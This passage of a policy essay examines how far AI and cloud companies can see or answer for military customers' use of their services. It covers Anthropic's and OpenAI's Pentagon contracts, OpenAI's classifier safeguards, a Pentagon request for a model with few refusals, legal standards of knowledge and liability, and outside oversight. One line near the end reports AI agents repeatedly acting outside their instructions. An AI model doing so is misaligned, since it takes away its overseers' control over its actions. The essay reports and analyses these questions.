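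### Confidence in February, uncertainty in June

In February, a source familiar with the contract talks told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied with its usage policy "in all cases". A company spokesperson said Anthropic worked closely with partners to ensure compliance. This suggests that Anthropic knew a good deal about military use.

Amodei gave a different impression in June. On 28 February, the first day of the American war with Iran, a missile had hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. US Central Command was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which draws on Claude and other AI tools to help generate targets. Asked whether Claude had played a role in the strike, Amodei replied, "we don't know exactly how these models were used." *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reports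 that he still thought the use had complied with Anthropic's policies, because "a human makes the final decision". The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late November.

The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that someone who doesn't know how the military used the model cannot know that its use followed this principle. That is true of the strike itself, but Amodei could still have known that Maven was designed to require human approval. He also hedged the claim with "I think".

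A person can approve a target without checking it carefully. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. A single officer could hardly have examined each one, but 50 officers working in parallel would have had 72 minutes per target. Only records of who approved what, and how quickly, could show whether officers actually reviewed the targets, and the military holds those records.

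A company can honestly be confident that its customer obeys the rules without having any way to check. The confidence reported in February may have rested on Palantir's assurances, on general briefings or on trust in a customer that had signed the policy. Cleared employees may also have known more than Amodei could repeat. But the more modest account in the court record is better supported, because it comes from sworn evidence that the other side had reason to attack, while the February report relies on an unnamed source.

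### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

OpenAI announced its own classified deal on 28 February, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists OpenAI's three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI criticised other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies, and claimed that its own design would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed these lines. Such verification would give OpenAI far more visibility into military use than Anthropic had.

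Under this design, the model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates the "safety stack", the classifiers and other safeguards around the model. OpenAI's security-cleared engineers and safety researchers work with the government, and the contract limits how the model may be used.

| Part of the agreement | What it could reveal to OpenAI | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | How much the military uses the model, and when | What the answers are for |
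| OpenAI's classifiers | Requests that look like a forbidden use | The legal authority for a request, and what happens after the answer |
| Cleared staff | Whatever their work requires them to see | Operations outside their need to know, and anything they may not tell managers |
| Contract terms | Nothing directly | Whether the military has broken them |

Running the model in the cloud keeps it off drones and other devices that OpenAI cannot reach. OpenAI concludes that the model could not power fully autonomous weapons, which it thinks would require a model on the device. But a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to a weapon over a radio link. It could also produce a list of targets that an officer approves with little scrutiny. Scientific American quotes Peter Asaro, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, who worries that such lists automate targeting even if a human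 formally decides.

Classifiers are the safeguard most likely to reveal a forbidden use, if someone at OpenAI can see the results. OpenAI wrote that it would run and update them, but did not say whether warnings leave the classified network or who receives them. Claude Gov also scored its prompts, but Anthropic never saw the scores.

Even if OpenAI received every warning, it could find the contract hard to apply. Under the agreement, the system must not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". Suppose an analyst asks the model to find which of 2,000 phone numbers were near a certain building on three dates. The prompt may not show whether the owners are Americans, whether a court has approved the search, or what the analyst intends. An OpenAI employee with a security clearance could ask, but the analyst might not be authorized to answer.

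OpenAI would also have to interpret military policy to recognise a breach of the autonomous weapons term, which applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says later changes in the law cannot loosen its limits, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at the time. The published wording gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but it does not clearly specify which version of the surveillance laws applies.

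The cleared staff could make the arrangement better than a usage policy alone, because a safety researcher who sees a worrying pattern on the network could immediately raise it with military lawyers. OpenAI's leaders would still be far from able to verify compliance. OpenAI can end the contract if the government violates it, but its leaders would first have to learn of the violation.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to employees. Anthropic competes directly with OpenAI and had just lost its government business, so his comment is weak evidence about how well the safeguards work.

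### The contracts released in September

On 8 September, The Intercept published over 400 pages of contract documents that it had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The documents, many of them heavily redacted, concern the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025 to build prototypes for the military. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a much closer relationship than a sale of software. All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision that sets up a two-way exchange.

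A company that helps the military build a prototype for sorting intelligence reports will learn what the prototype is meant to do and how well it works, so it has a better idea of the end use than a firm that sells access to a general chatbot. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher on military technology at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the engineers were working "in lockstep" with the military.

A supplier can know what a tool is for without seeing each use. Anthropic's agreement contained the same provision, yet Anthropic could not view the military's prompts. The provision therefore did not by itself give Anthropic access to classified records, though it may never have applied to the copies of Claude that the military used through Palantir. OpenAI's contract is the only released one that reflects a deployment on a classified network, and the other companies' equivalent documents could change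 these conclusions.

The companies also agreed to provide the government with "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict the dangers of their future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that she doubted AI companies are good at such forecasts. A company can make these forecasts without knowing how the Pentagon has used its models.

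#### The request for few refusals

A version of OpenAI's contract labelled "P00003" calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had rejected this wording and that the final contract does not include it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt OpenAI's account. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the released text was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

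The documents show that the Pentagon wanted the clause. It is still unclear whether OpenAI accepted it, because an agency can release the wrong file and its lawyer can confirm it by mistake. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing that page of the signed contract, if the Pentagon allowed it.

A military can have legitimate reasons to ask for few refusals. A model that declines to summarise a report on bomb damage is useless to an army, and Anthropic also made Claude Gov refuse less. But refusals are one of the few safeguards that work without anyone monitoring use. OpenAI's classifiers could partly replace them, because a classifier can flag a request even if the model answers it. If the military controlled the classifiers as well, OpenAI would no longer control anything in the software.

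### Should a supplier judge lawful use?

The Pentagon objects to Anthropic's terms partly on democratic grounds. Voters choose a president, who appoints a secretary of war, and both answer to Congress and the courts, while nobody elected Amodei. On this view, a company that forbids a lawful use substitutes its judgement for the public's. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the military.

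A senior official complained to Axios that Anthropic's two bans leave a large grey area, and that the Pentagon cannot negotiate every use with a supplier. Military planners told Albergotti that they feared losing access to a tool in the middle of an operation. Albergotti recalls reports that Elon Musk cut off his Starlink satellite service during a Ukrainian operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), speaking for a think tank close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he argues that an essential supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

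The democratic premise is weakest for the most secret uses of AI, because voters cannot judge a use they never hear about. The restrictions that keep out the supplier also keep out the public. Inspectors and congressional committees can get past some of these restrictions, so some accountability remains, but it depends on a few people with clearances.

The word "lawful" also offers only weak protection against surveillance. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, officials defended the programme as legal. Agencies can also buy personal data from commercial brokers, and a model can combine it far faster than the human analysts lawmakers had in mind. On 2 March, the Pentagon accepted wording in OpenAI's contract that covers commercially acquired data. It was evidently willing to agree to some written limits on surveillance,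 at least if it regarded them as restating the law.

Supporters of the Pentagon can argue that a company's terms are a poor substitute for legislation, and they are right that Congress should write the general rules. Until Congress fills any gaps in the law, a company still has to decide what it is willing to sell to the Pentagon, as it would with any other customer.

The fear of sudden interference by a supplier fits Starlink better than Claude. SpaceX operates the Starlink satellites and can switch off service, whereas Anthropic could not reach Claude once the military had it. The Pentagon's choice of OpenAI makes the fear harder to believe. OpenAI says the Pentagon accepted a system in which OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over the safeguards and can update them, which is more control after deployment than Anthropic had. Either the Pentagon can tolerate such control from a supplier it trusts,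 or OpenAI has less of it than its announcement implies.

Even if a company can't shut off its tool remotely, its contract can disrupt a mission, because a careful commander may stop using the tool once a lawyer says the contract forbids that use. Albergotti compares Anthropic with the maker of a fighter jet, who may warn that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain force but does not demand a promise that no pilot will exceed it. Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was largely a warning of this kind, which the Pentagon could have accepted as advice. The surveillance ban was different because Anthropic objected to some surveillance even if Claude did it well.

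These arguments give the Pentagon good reason to choose another supplier if it dislikes Anthropic's terms, but much less reason to punish the company beyond that. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could switch, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warns that threatening a company over its limits teaches the whole industry that "responsibility is a liability". The other suppliers had also learned that asking about an operation could hurt their business.

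### Is an unverifiable limit worth anything?

Critics of both companies can argue that the dispute was over written terms with no practical effect, because a ban works only if someone can detect a breach. The supplier cannot see the prompts, the customer decides for itself what the ban means, and secrecy prevents anyone else from checking. On this view, the ban restrains nobody, and the company looks principled while its model helps choose targets. OpenAI made part of this argument when it rejected usage policies as the main safeguard.

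The Pentagon's behaviour suggests that restrictions can matter even when the supplier cannot enforce them. It spent months trying to remove two restrictions that Anthropic could not enforce, then blacklisted the company over them. Officials may have objected mainly to the principle or the publicity. But they also complained that the restrictions would get in the way, which would make little sense if everybody planned to ignore them. Large organisations have lawyers who read contracts, and many officers follow rules even when no outsider can check.

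A soldier, a contractor or an inspector might also detect a breach, and a written ban gives that person something definite to report. Microsoft learned from journalists about the Israeli military's stored phone calls, and could then act because its terms forbade mass surveillance and let it suspend the service. Anthropic would have had the ban but could not have shut off the model the military already had, though it could have refused to supply the next one.

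A ban is much weaker when its key terms are vague. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" work on what counts as illegal surveillance of Americans. If the military's lawyers adopt a narrow reading and keep it secret, everyone inside the military may believe they are obeying the ban, even though the supplier would say they had broken it.

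Training a model to refuse prohibited uses reduces the need for outside inspection, but the model still depends on what its users tell it. If an analyst labels a set of messages as foreign, Claude or ChatGPT has no independent way to find out that the senders live in Ohio.

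## When a provider counts as knowing

Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have all answered questions about military customers by explaining what they could not see. The law defines knowing in several ways, and whether that explanation excuses a company depends on which definition applies. Under some definitions, a company can count as knowing something even if nobody told its managers.

### Four standards of knowledge

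A company has actual knowledge of a misuse if its people are certain, or practically certain, that it is happening. Awareness of a high probability is a lower standard. For example, a pawnbroker who buys forty boxed phones from the same teenager may not know that they are stolen, but he probably thinks it is very likely.

A company should have known about a misuse if a reasonably careful company in its position would have found out. Lawyers also call this "reason to know". The staff's actual beliefs don't matter, so an honest but careless company can fail this test.

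A court can treat a defendant as if he had known a fact when he was deliberately ignorant of it, or wilfully blind. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning about it. A pawnbroker who buys phones from a teenager meets both conditions if he believes they are very likely stolen and tells the teenager never to mention where they come from.

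Lawmakers can choose among these standards or combine them. The U.S. Treasury's *§ 850.216* (2024), part of its rules on investment in Chinese technology, lists actual knowledge, awareness of a high probability and reason to know, any one of which is enough. Other laws use only the word "knowingly" and leave judges to decide what it covers.

### A hundredfold rise in storage

Suppose a cloud firm rents storage to a foreign army. Over two years the army's data grows from 100 terabytes to 10,000. A newspaper then reports, citing unnamed officers, that the army is recording the phone calls of a whole region and keeping them on the firm's servers. The firm has promised in its contract that its staff will never open customers' files.

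| Standard | After the growth alone | After the article |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | No. The firm knows how much data there is but not what it contains | No, unless an employee already knew |
| Awareness of a high probability | No. Backups or drone footage could explain the growth | Possibly, if managers find the article detailed and credible |
| Should have known | Perhaps, if a careful firm would have asked about the growth | Probably, if simple enquiries would have confirmed the story |
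| Deliberate ignorance | No | Only if managers think the story is probably true and take steps to avoid confirming it |

Some invented figures show how the two pieces of evidence combine. Suppose 1 in 50 of the armies that rent storage keep intercepted calls on this scale. Suppose also that such rapid growth is ten times as common among those armies as among the others, and that an article this detailed is twenty times as likely to appear if the story is true as if it is false. The probability that the story is true is then 17% given the growth alone, 29% given the article alone, and 80% given both.

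A reader who sees only the article should therefore doubt it, but the firm, which also has the bills, should think it is probably true. If the newspaper's sources guessed the story from the growth in storage, the two pieces of evidence overlap and 80% is too high. None of the rules below sets a percentage for "high probability", so a firm's lawyers could still argue about whether 80% qualifies.

The same reasoning applies to automated warnings. In the earlier example of a classifier whose flags were right about 1% of the time, a single flag would not make anyone aware of a high probability of misuse, but ninety-nine flags on one account might. Courts have rarely had to decide whether a company "knows" something that only its software has recorded.

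### US export rules

BIS, the US export-control bureau, has an unusually explicit definition of knowledge, which includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts".

The definition also mentions "reason to know", but only as another way of saying "knowledge". BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed adding a "reasonable person" test and replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not". The current definition contains neither phrase. Evidence that made misuse 60% likely would have met the 2004 wording but might not meet the current one.

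Under BIS guidance, an exporter can normally rely on what its customer says. Once a "red flag" appears, such as a bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, the exporter must ask about the end use and end user. If it cannot explain the red flag and goes ahead anyway, it risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation. It can instead hold back the sale and submit the facts to BIS.

The guidance warns companies, "Do not self-blind." A company must not, for example, instruct its sales staff to discourage customers from talking about the end use. The guidance also notes that one employee's knowledge can count as the whole company's. A provider whose employees hold foreign security clearances might therefore count as knowing something that those employees are legally barred from telling it.

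These rules would not cover the army's storage account, because BIS has not generally treated renting computing over a network as an export. They would apply if the firm also shipped servers to the army that need a licence for certain end uses. The article would then be a red flag, and the firm would have to ask questions before sending more servers. Its old promise not to open files would probably not count as self-blinding, because the guidance concerns information that reaches a company "in the normal course of business", and the contents of customers' files don't reach it that way. The firm would be self-blinding if it told engineers after the article to stop discussing the project with the army.

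One red flag on the bureau's list applies to cloud providers that help train certain advanced AI models for foreign customers. These providers should ask whether the customers intend to export the finished model. But the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that added this item, so it may have little practical effect.

Penalties under these rules can be large. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) describes a $140 million resolution in July 2025 with Cadence Design Systems, an exporter of chip-design software, over sales to China. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and its separate settlement with BIS depended on what it had reason to know as well as what it actually knew. In another case, BIS treated an outside tip-off as evidence of a company's knowledge. GW Thompson Law questions whether that was fair, since the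 charging letter did not show that anyone at the company had read the warning. The cloud firm could not easily argue that nobody had seen a warning if the newspaper had asked it for comment.

### The UN Guiding Principles

Principle 13 of the voluntary UN Guiding Principles distinguishes between companies that cause harm, those that contribute to it, and those whose operations, products or services are "directly linked" to it through a business relationship. Under the principle, companies should try to prevent or reduce linked harm "even if they have not contributed to those impacts" (Global NAPs, *Guiding Principle 13*).

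A firm can be directly linked to harm it doesn't know about. If the army uses the recordings to make unlawful arrests, the firm's storage is linked to those arrests whether or not anyone at the firm suspects it. But in a 2017 opinion about banks, the UN human rights office advised that a company that learns of linked harm and fails to take reasonable steps may eventually contribute to it. This matters because the principles expect companies to help repair harm they contribute to, but not harm they are only linked to.

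Principle 17 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) describes human rights due diligence, in which a company should assess the harm it may be involved in, act on the findings, track whether its response works, and communicate what it has done. The company should keep doing this because risks change. The hundredfold growth would therefore give the cloud firm a reason for a new assessment even before the article appeared.

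The firm could make this assessment without opening any files. The principles recommend consulting people who may be affected, and a former prisoner whose interrogators played back his phone calls may know more about the archive than the firm's engineers. The firm could also ask the army, search its own emails and interview its staff, as Microsoft did.

Principle 19 deals with leverage, a company's ability to change its partner's behaviour. A company that lacks leverage should try to gain some. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm that leaving would cause. A provider that has signed away its right to suspend service has given up much of its leverage in advance.

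The UN human rights office's technology project, OHCHR B-Tech, has applied the principles to end use. Its paper *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) says companies should take "positive and proactive steps" to scrutinise their own practices and to influence their business partners. A provider that waits for a newspaper to investigate its customers does not meet this standard. A companion paper, *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), presents the principles as a way for companies to focus their attention and resources, so the principles do not require equal scrutiny of everyone.

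### EU law on hosts

The EU's Digital Services Act treats cloud storage as hosting. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for a customer's illegal content if it has no "actual knowledge" of it. To be safe from claims for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts or circumstances that make the illegality "apparent". Once it has such knowledge or awareness, it keeps its protection only if it acts quickly to remove the content or disable access. A host that loses this protection is not automatically liable, because a claimant still has to show that it broke some other law.

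Article 8 bars any "general obligation" on hosts to monitor what they store or to search actively for signs of illegal activity. The EU has had a similar rule since 2000. In a 2012 case, a Belgian music-rights society wanted the social network Netlog to filter everything its users stored. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the filter because it would have burdened the company, affected users' privacy and risked blocking lawful material. National courts can still order a host to remove specific content, and a host can choose to monitor its customers.

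In the invented case, these rules would not require the firm to investigate the growth in storage, but the effect of the newspaper article is less clear. Under Article 16, a formal notice gives a host knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A newspaper article is not a formal notice, though a host can also learn about illegal content in other ways. This article identifies no files, and the recordings' legality could depend on where the army made them and on its country's security laws. A judge might well decide that their illegality was not yet apparent.

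The firm would have much more trouble claiming ignorance if a prisoner's lawyer sent it a court ruling that the recordings were illegal, along with the name of the storage account. Its promise not to look at the files would be little help, because it can disable an account without opening them. But the Act covers services offered to people and organisations in the EU, so it might not protect or bind the firm when it rents a Dutch data centre to an army outside the EU.

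### What EU due diligence law requires about customers

*Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires large companies to look for human rights and environmental harm in their own operations, their subsidiaries and parts of their business partners' operations. Amendments in February 2026 limited it to fewer companies. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with a turnover above €1.5 billion within the EU. Some franchising and licensing businesses have separate thresholds.

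The largest cloud providers will probably meet these conditions, but many AI companies will not. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to pass the necessary laws and must apply most of them from 26 July 2029, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026).

Even companies subject to the directive have very few duties concerning their customers. After the point of sale, the directive covers only business partners that distribute, transport or store a company's product on its behalf. "Storage" here means something like a warehouse that holds the company's goods, not a data centre that holds a customer's files. The army is not distributing anything for the cloud firm, so the firm has no general duty to examine how the army uses its storage. The 2024 version already had this limit.

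The duty to consider harm is clearer for customers than for providers. A large European bank may have to consider human rights harm at its cloud provider, but the provider does not have to consider how the bank uses its services.

A victim could argue that storing the recordings is part of the cloud firm's "own operations", which the directive does cover. For some human rights, the directive's test is whether the company "could have reasonably foreseen the risk", a version of the should-have-known standard. But this argument is hard to reconcile with the decision to exclude customers' use of a product, and no court can settle it until national laws take effect.

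### US law on aiding wrongdoing

In American law, a company can know that a customer is doing wrong and still not be liable for helping. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. His relatives sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an antiterrorism law that covers anyone who aids such an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms to recruit members and raise money.

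The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies, even though it assumed these allegations were true. It held that aiding requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrongdoing. The companies had given the Islamic State the same service as everyone else, and the court found no general duty to cut off customers who misused it.

The court drew on *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a woman who kept the accounts and typed letters for her partner's trade in stolen goods. He killed a man during a burglary. She said she knew nothing about the burglaries, but the judges inferred that she understood the business was criminal and held her liable for the death.

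A cloud firm that sells standard storage through its website is more like Twitter than like the burglar's partner. It is less like Twitter if its engineers spend months designing a special archive with the army. The antiterrorism law itself would probably not apply, because its aiding provision covers attacks by designated terrorist organisations.

#### The Cisco ruling

Foreigners abused by governments used to sue under another law, the Alien Tort Statute of 1789. In 2011, members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, sued the American networking company Cisco. They alleged that Cisco had designed a surveillance system called Golden Shield that Chinese officials used to find, arrest and torture them. According to the complaint, Cisco marketed its technology in China as useful against Falun Gong, and engineers in California built and maintained the system. If this is true, Cisco was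 far more involved than the cloud firm in the invented case.

Cisco won its U.S. Supreme Court case, *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), on 23 June. Six of the nine justices held that courts may not create new claims under the statute for violations of international law. Since no such claim exists, nobody can be liable for aiding the violation. Eight justices also agreed that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 does not cover people who aid torture.

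In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether Cisco knew what its system was for, and no trial had tested the allegations. When the court agreed to hear the case, it also left out the question of whether a victim must prove a supplier's purpose or only its knowledge. The answer could have decided many cases. For example, a cloud firm that knows an army will misuse its storage, but cares only about being paid, would meet a knowledge standard but not a purpose standard.

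The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief for Cisco, welcomed the result and stressed that Cisco's sales were lawful under Commerce Department regulations. That is a good answer to the charge that Cisco broke export rules, but it doesn't rebut the plaintiffs' allegation that Cisco tailored the system to persecution.

David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief for the losing side, criticised the ruling in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026). The ruling removed a major threat to companies, though his title overstates the effect a little, because export controls and criminal law still apply. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) notes that aiding-and-abetting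 suits could drag on for years and be expensive to defend, whatever their merits. The court observed that few plaintiffs had won final judgments but many more had obtained large settlements.

People the army recorded would now have little chance of suing the cloud firm under federal human rights law, even if its emails proved it knew everything. They could try state law or a foreign court, and prosecutors could bring criminal charges in some cases. The Intercept notes that Lafarge, a French cement company, pleaded guilty in the United States over its business in Syrian territory held by the Islamic State. It also reports that there is almost no precedent on whether supplying software to a military that commits atrocities makes a company complicit.

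### "We could not see, so we are not responsible"

Providers' defence, stated as an argument, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The provider could not see what its customer was doing.
2. Nobody is responsible for harm they could not have known about.
3. So the provider is not responsible for the harm.

The first premise is sometimes literally true. An AI company whose model runs on a disconnected military network has no technical way to read the prompts. In other cases, the provider could have opened the files but had promised by contract not to. It may also have had other evidence, such as correspondence with the customer. Even without access to the recordings, the cloud firm could see the growth, read news reports and ask its engineers what they had built.

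The second premise is plausible when someone's ignorance is not their fault. But a driver who chooses to drive at night without headlights is responsible for hitting a pedestrian he could not see. A provider can reply that it is more like a postal service, which carries sealed letters and is not to blame for the threats inside. This is a good reply for most customers, because the postal service has a good reason not to open letters and each letter carries very little risk. Yet we would blame the postal service if it kept delivering one sender's parcels after learning that several had exploded.

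The conclusion also confuses two kinds of responsibility. A provider may deserve no blame for what its customer did before the article and still have a duty to respond afterwards. Being unable to see the customer's activity earlier does not justify doing nothing now that the provider has a credible warning.

### Signing a contract that prevents seeing

A provider might be at fault for agreeing to terms that keep it from finding out how its technology is used. The Nimbus contract raises this question most clearly, because Google had warned internally, before signing, about the risk of abuse and its lack of visibility. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an expert on human rights law and the laws of war, told The Intercept that the document suggests "at least the awareness of the likelihood of violations".

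That is probably not enough for deliberate ignorance in the strict American sense. Google knew of a general risk, but the 2011 test requires belief in a high probability of a particular fact. A provider may also accept such terms because the customer insists on them, rather than to avoid learning something. The Guiding Principles set a lower standard. A provider that expects serious harm but accepts terms that prevent it from assessing or responding to that harm makes due diligence nearly impossible.

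A provider is at fault when it accepts terms that remove every means of responding to a foreseeable risk of grave harm. If it gives up even the right to ask questions and suspend the account, it has agreed to keep serving the customer whatever it later learns. Confidentiality alone is not a fault, since hospitals and banks need it too.

A contract that was reasonable when signed may also become unreasonable. Andreas Schüller, of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, told The Intercept that a company must react if the risk of misuse grows, and that ignoring the change increases its exposure to liability. Google, for example, signed the Nimbus contract before the war in Gaza. A term that lets either party reopen the contract when a war begins would handle this better than trying to foresee every use at the start.

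### The reward for not looking

If providers are liable only for misuse they know about, they have a reason not to find out. Suppose a customer pays a provider $50 million, and there is a 5% chance that the customer is seriously misusing the service. An investigation would cost $1 million and reveal any misuse, in which case the provider would have to drop the customer. Investigating would therefore cost the provider $3.5 million on average, which is the $1 million for the investigation plus 5% of the $50 million. If liability requires actual knowledge, the provider can avoid both this cost and any liability by not investigating.

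A should-have-known standard makes ignorance more expensive, but perhaps not enough to make providers investigate. Suppose outsiders expose one in five cases of misuse. A provider that doesn't investigate then has a 1% chance of paying a penalty, so investigating would be cheaper only if the penalty exceeded $350 million. Cadence's $140 million penalty would be too small. Bad publicity and angry employees give providers other reasons to investigate, and some managers would want to stop the misuse even if doing so lost them money. Still, changing the legal standard may have little effect if outsiders rarely discover misuse.

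The rule on deliberate ignorance is meant to remove this incentive. It works against an executive who hears a rumour and orders staff not to look into it, but less well against a company that adopted a policy, years before any rumour and for mostly good reasons, of not looking at any customer's files.

Lawmakers can also protect companies that investigate. Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a host does not lose its protection from liability merely because it searches voluntarily and in good faith for illegal content. This removes one reason not to look, but the host still has to act on what it finds, and may lose a valuable customer by doing so.

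### The cost to innocent customers

Requiring providers to examine every customer would make it much harder for them to claim ignorance, but it would be expensive. A provider with 200,000 business customers that spent 20 hours a year on each would need 4 million hours, the work of more than 2,000 full-time employees. Customers would pay higher prices, and small providers might leave the market. If providers also had to read customers' files, this would expose private information about patients, clients and journalists' sources who have nothing to do with any misuse.

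Providers could protect themselves more cheaply by refusing customers who look risky. Banks have done this under rules against financing terrorism, closing the accounts of charities that work in war zones. A cloud provider that feared liability for every misuse might turn away a human rights group that stores recordings of torture victims, because the group's files could look much like an interrogator's to the provider.

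Companies can also meet a broad duty with paperwork. Cuatrecasas' *CS3D risk-based approach* describes how companies sent long, nearly identical questionnaires to all their business partners and argues that this was never proper due diligence. The revised EU directive discourages the practice. A questionnaire would reveal little about the army, which could answer that it obeys the law.

These objections are strong against a duty to watch everyone, but much weaker against a duty to respond to specific and credible warnings, which is roughly what the American export guidance requires. If the provider received such warnings about 50 customers each year and spent 200 hours on each, it would need about six full-time employees. It could begin by checking its own records and asking the customer for an explanation, without opening the customer's files. If the customer refused to answer, the provider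 could stop selling it more storage while deciding whether to suspend the account.

Even this narrower duty could harm innocent customers, since a competitor or a hostile government can plant a false story. The provider would have to assess how credible the source of an allegation is and give the customer a chance to rebut it. The duty would also do little for victims no journalist, lawyer or employee has heard about, because the provider would have no warning.

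## Oversight by auditors, employees, shareholders, courts and regulators

A provider that must respond to credible warnings needs someone to give them. Oversight is the ability to see how a customer uses a service, judge that use against a rule, and act on the judgement. Few people can do all three. For example, an intelligence officer may know exactly what a customer's archive contains but have no power to close it, and the company managers who can close the account may not know what is in it.

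Three questions help to compare the people and institutions that attempt oversight:

- What can they see?
- Who can block them, by withholding evidence, cutting passages from a report or removing them from their posts?
- What can they stop?

Overseers with little power can still matter if they pass on what they know. Microsoft's managers disabled the accounts in September 2025 only after officers had spoken to journalists, the journalists had published what they learned, and lawyers had searched the company's records.

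### Law firms that the provider chooses

A law firm working for a provider can read internal emails, question staff and study contracts that no outsider has seen. But the provider decides what the firm investigates and how much the public learns. Microsoft chose Covington & Burling, did not give it access to the Israeli defence ministry's files, and published only a summary of the firm's findings.

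An investor briefing, *MICROSOFT HAS A DUE DILIGENCE PROBLEM*, criticises this practice, noting that Microsoft has a long commercial relationship with Covington and that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was once a partner there. The digital rights group EFF wrote that Covington also carried out the first review, which found no evidence of harm, but according to the briefing Microsoft has never confirmed that the firm did so. Smith's old job is weak evidence of bias, especially since Covington supported parts of the allegations in the second review. If Covington did both reviews, it had to examine its own earlier failure, which is a better reason for concern.

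In 2023, two years before The Guardian's article, Microsoft had another law firm, Foley Hoag, assess its cloud sales to American police and immigration agencies. Foley Hoag found no direct evidence of harm, but it also found that Microsoft's teams did not typically follow a formal process for identifying human rights risks. It made 23 recommendations, including that Microsoft consider assessing its business with military agencies. Foley Hoag had no power to enforce them, and according to the briefing, Microsoft has not publicly confirmed that it ever assessed its military business.

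Listed companies also choose their financial auditors, but the law sets much of what those auditors examine and forbids many ties between auditor and client. No comparable law governs reviews of what a provider's customers do.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, after AI agents repeatedly acted outside their instructions, two AI companies agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from the evaluator METR. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six evaluators have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and that Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them.

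Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

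Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information from a study, published three weeks later, of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers know that they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

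#### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. Two months later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its terms are unusually detailed:

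- Transluce's staff work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, after OpenAI has approved each of them.
- They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
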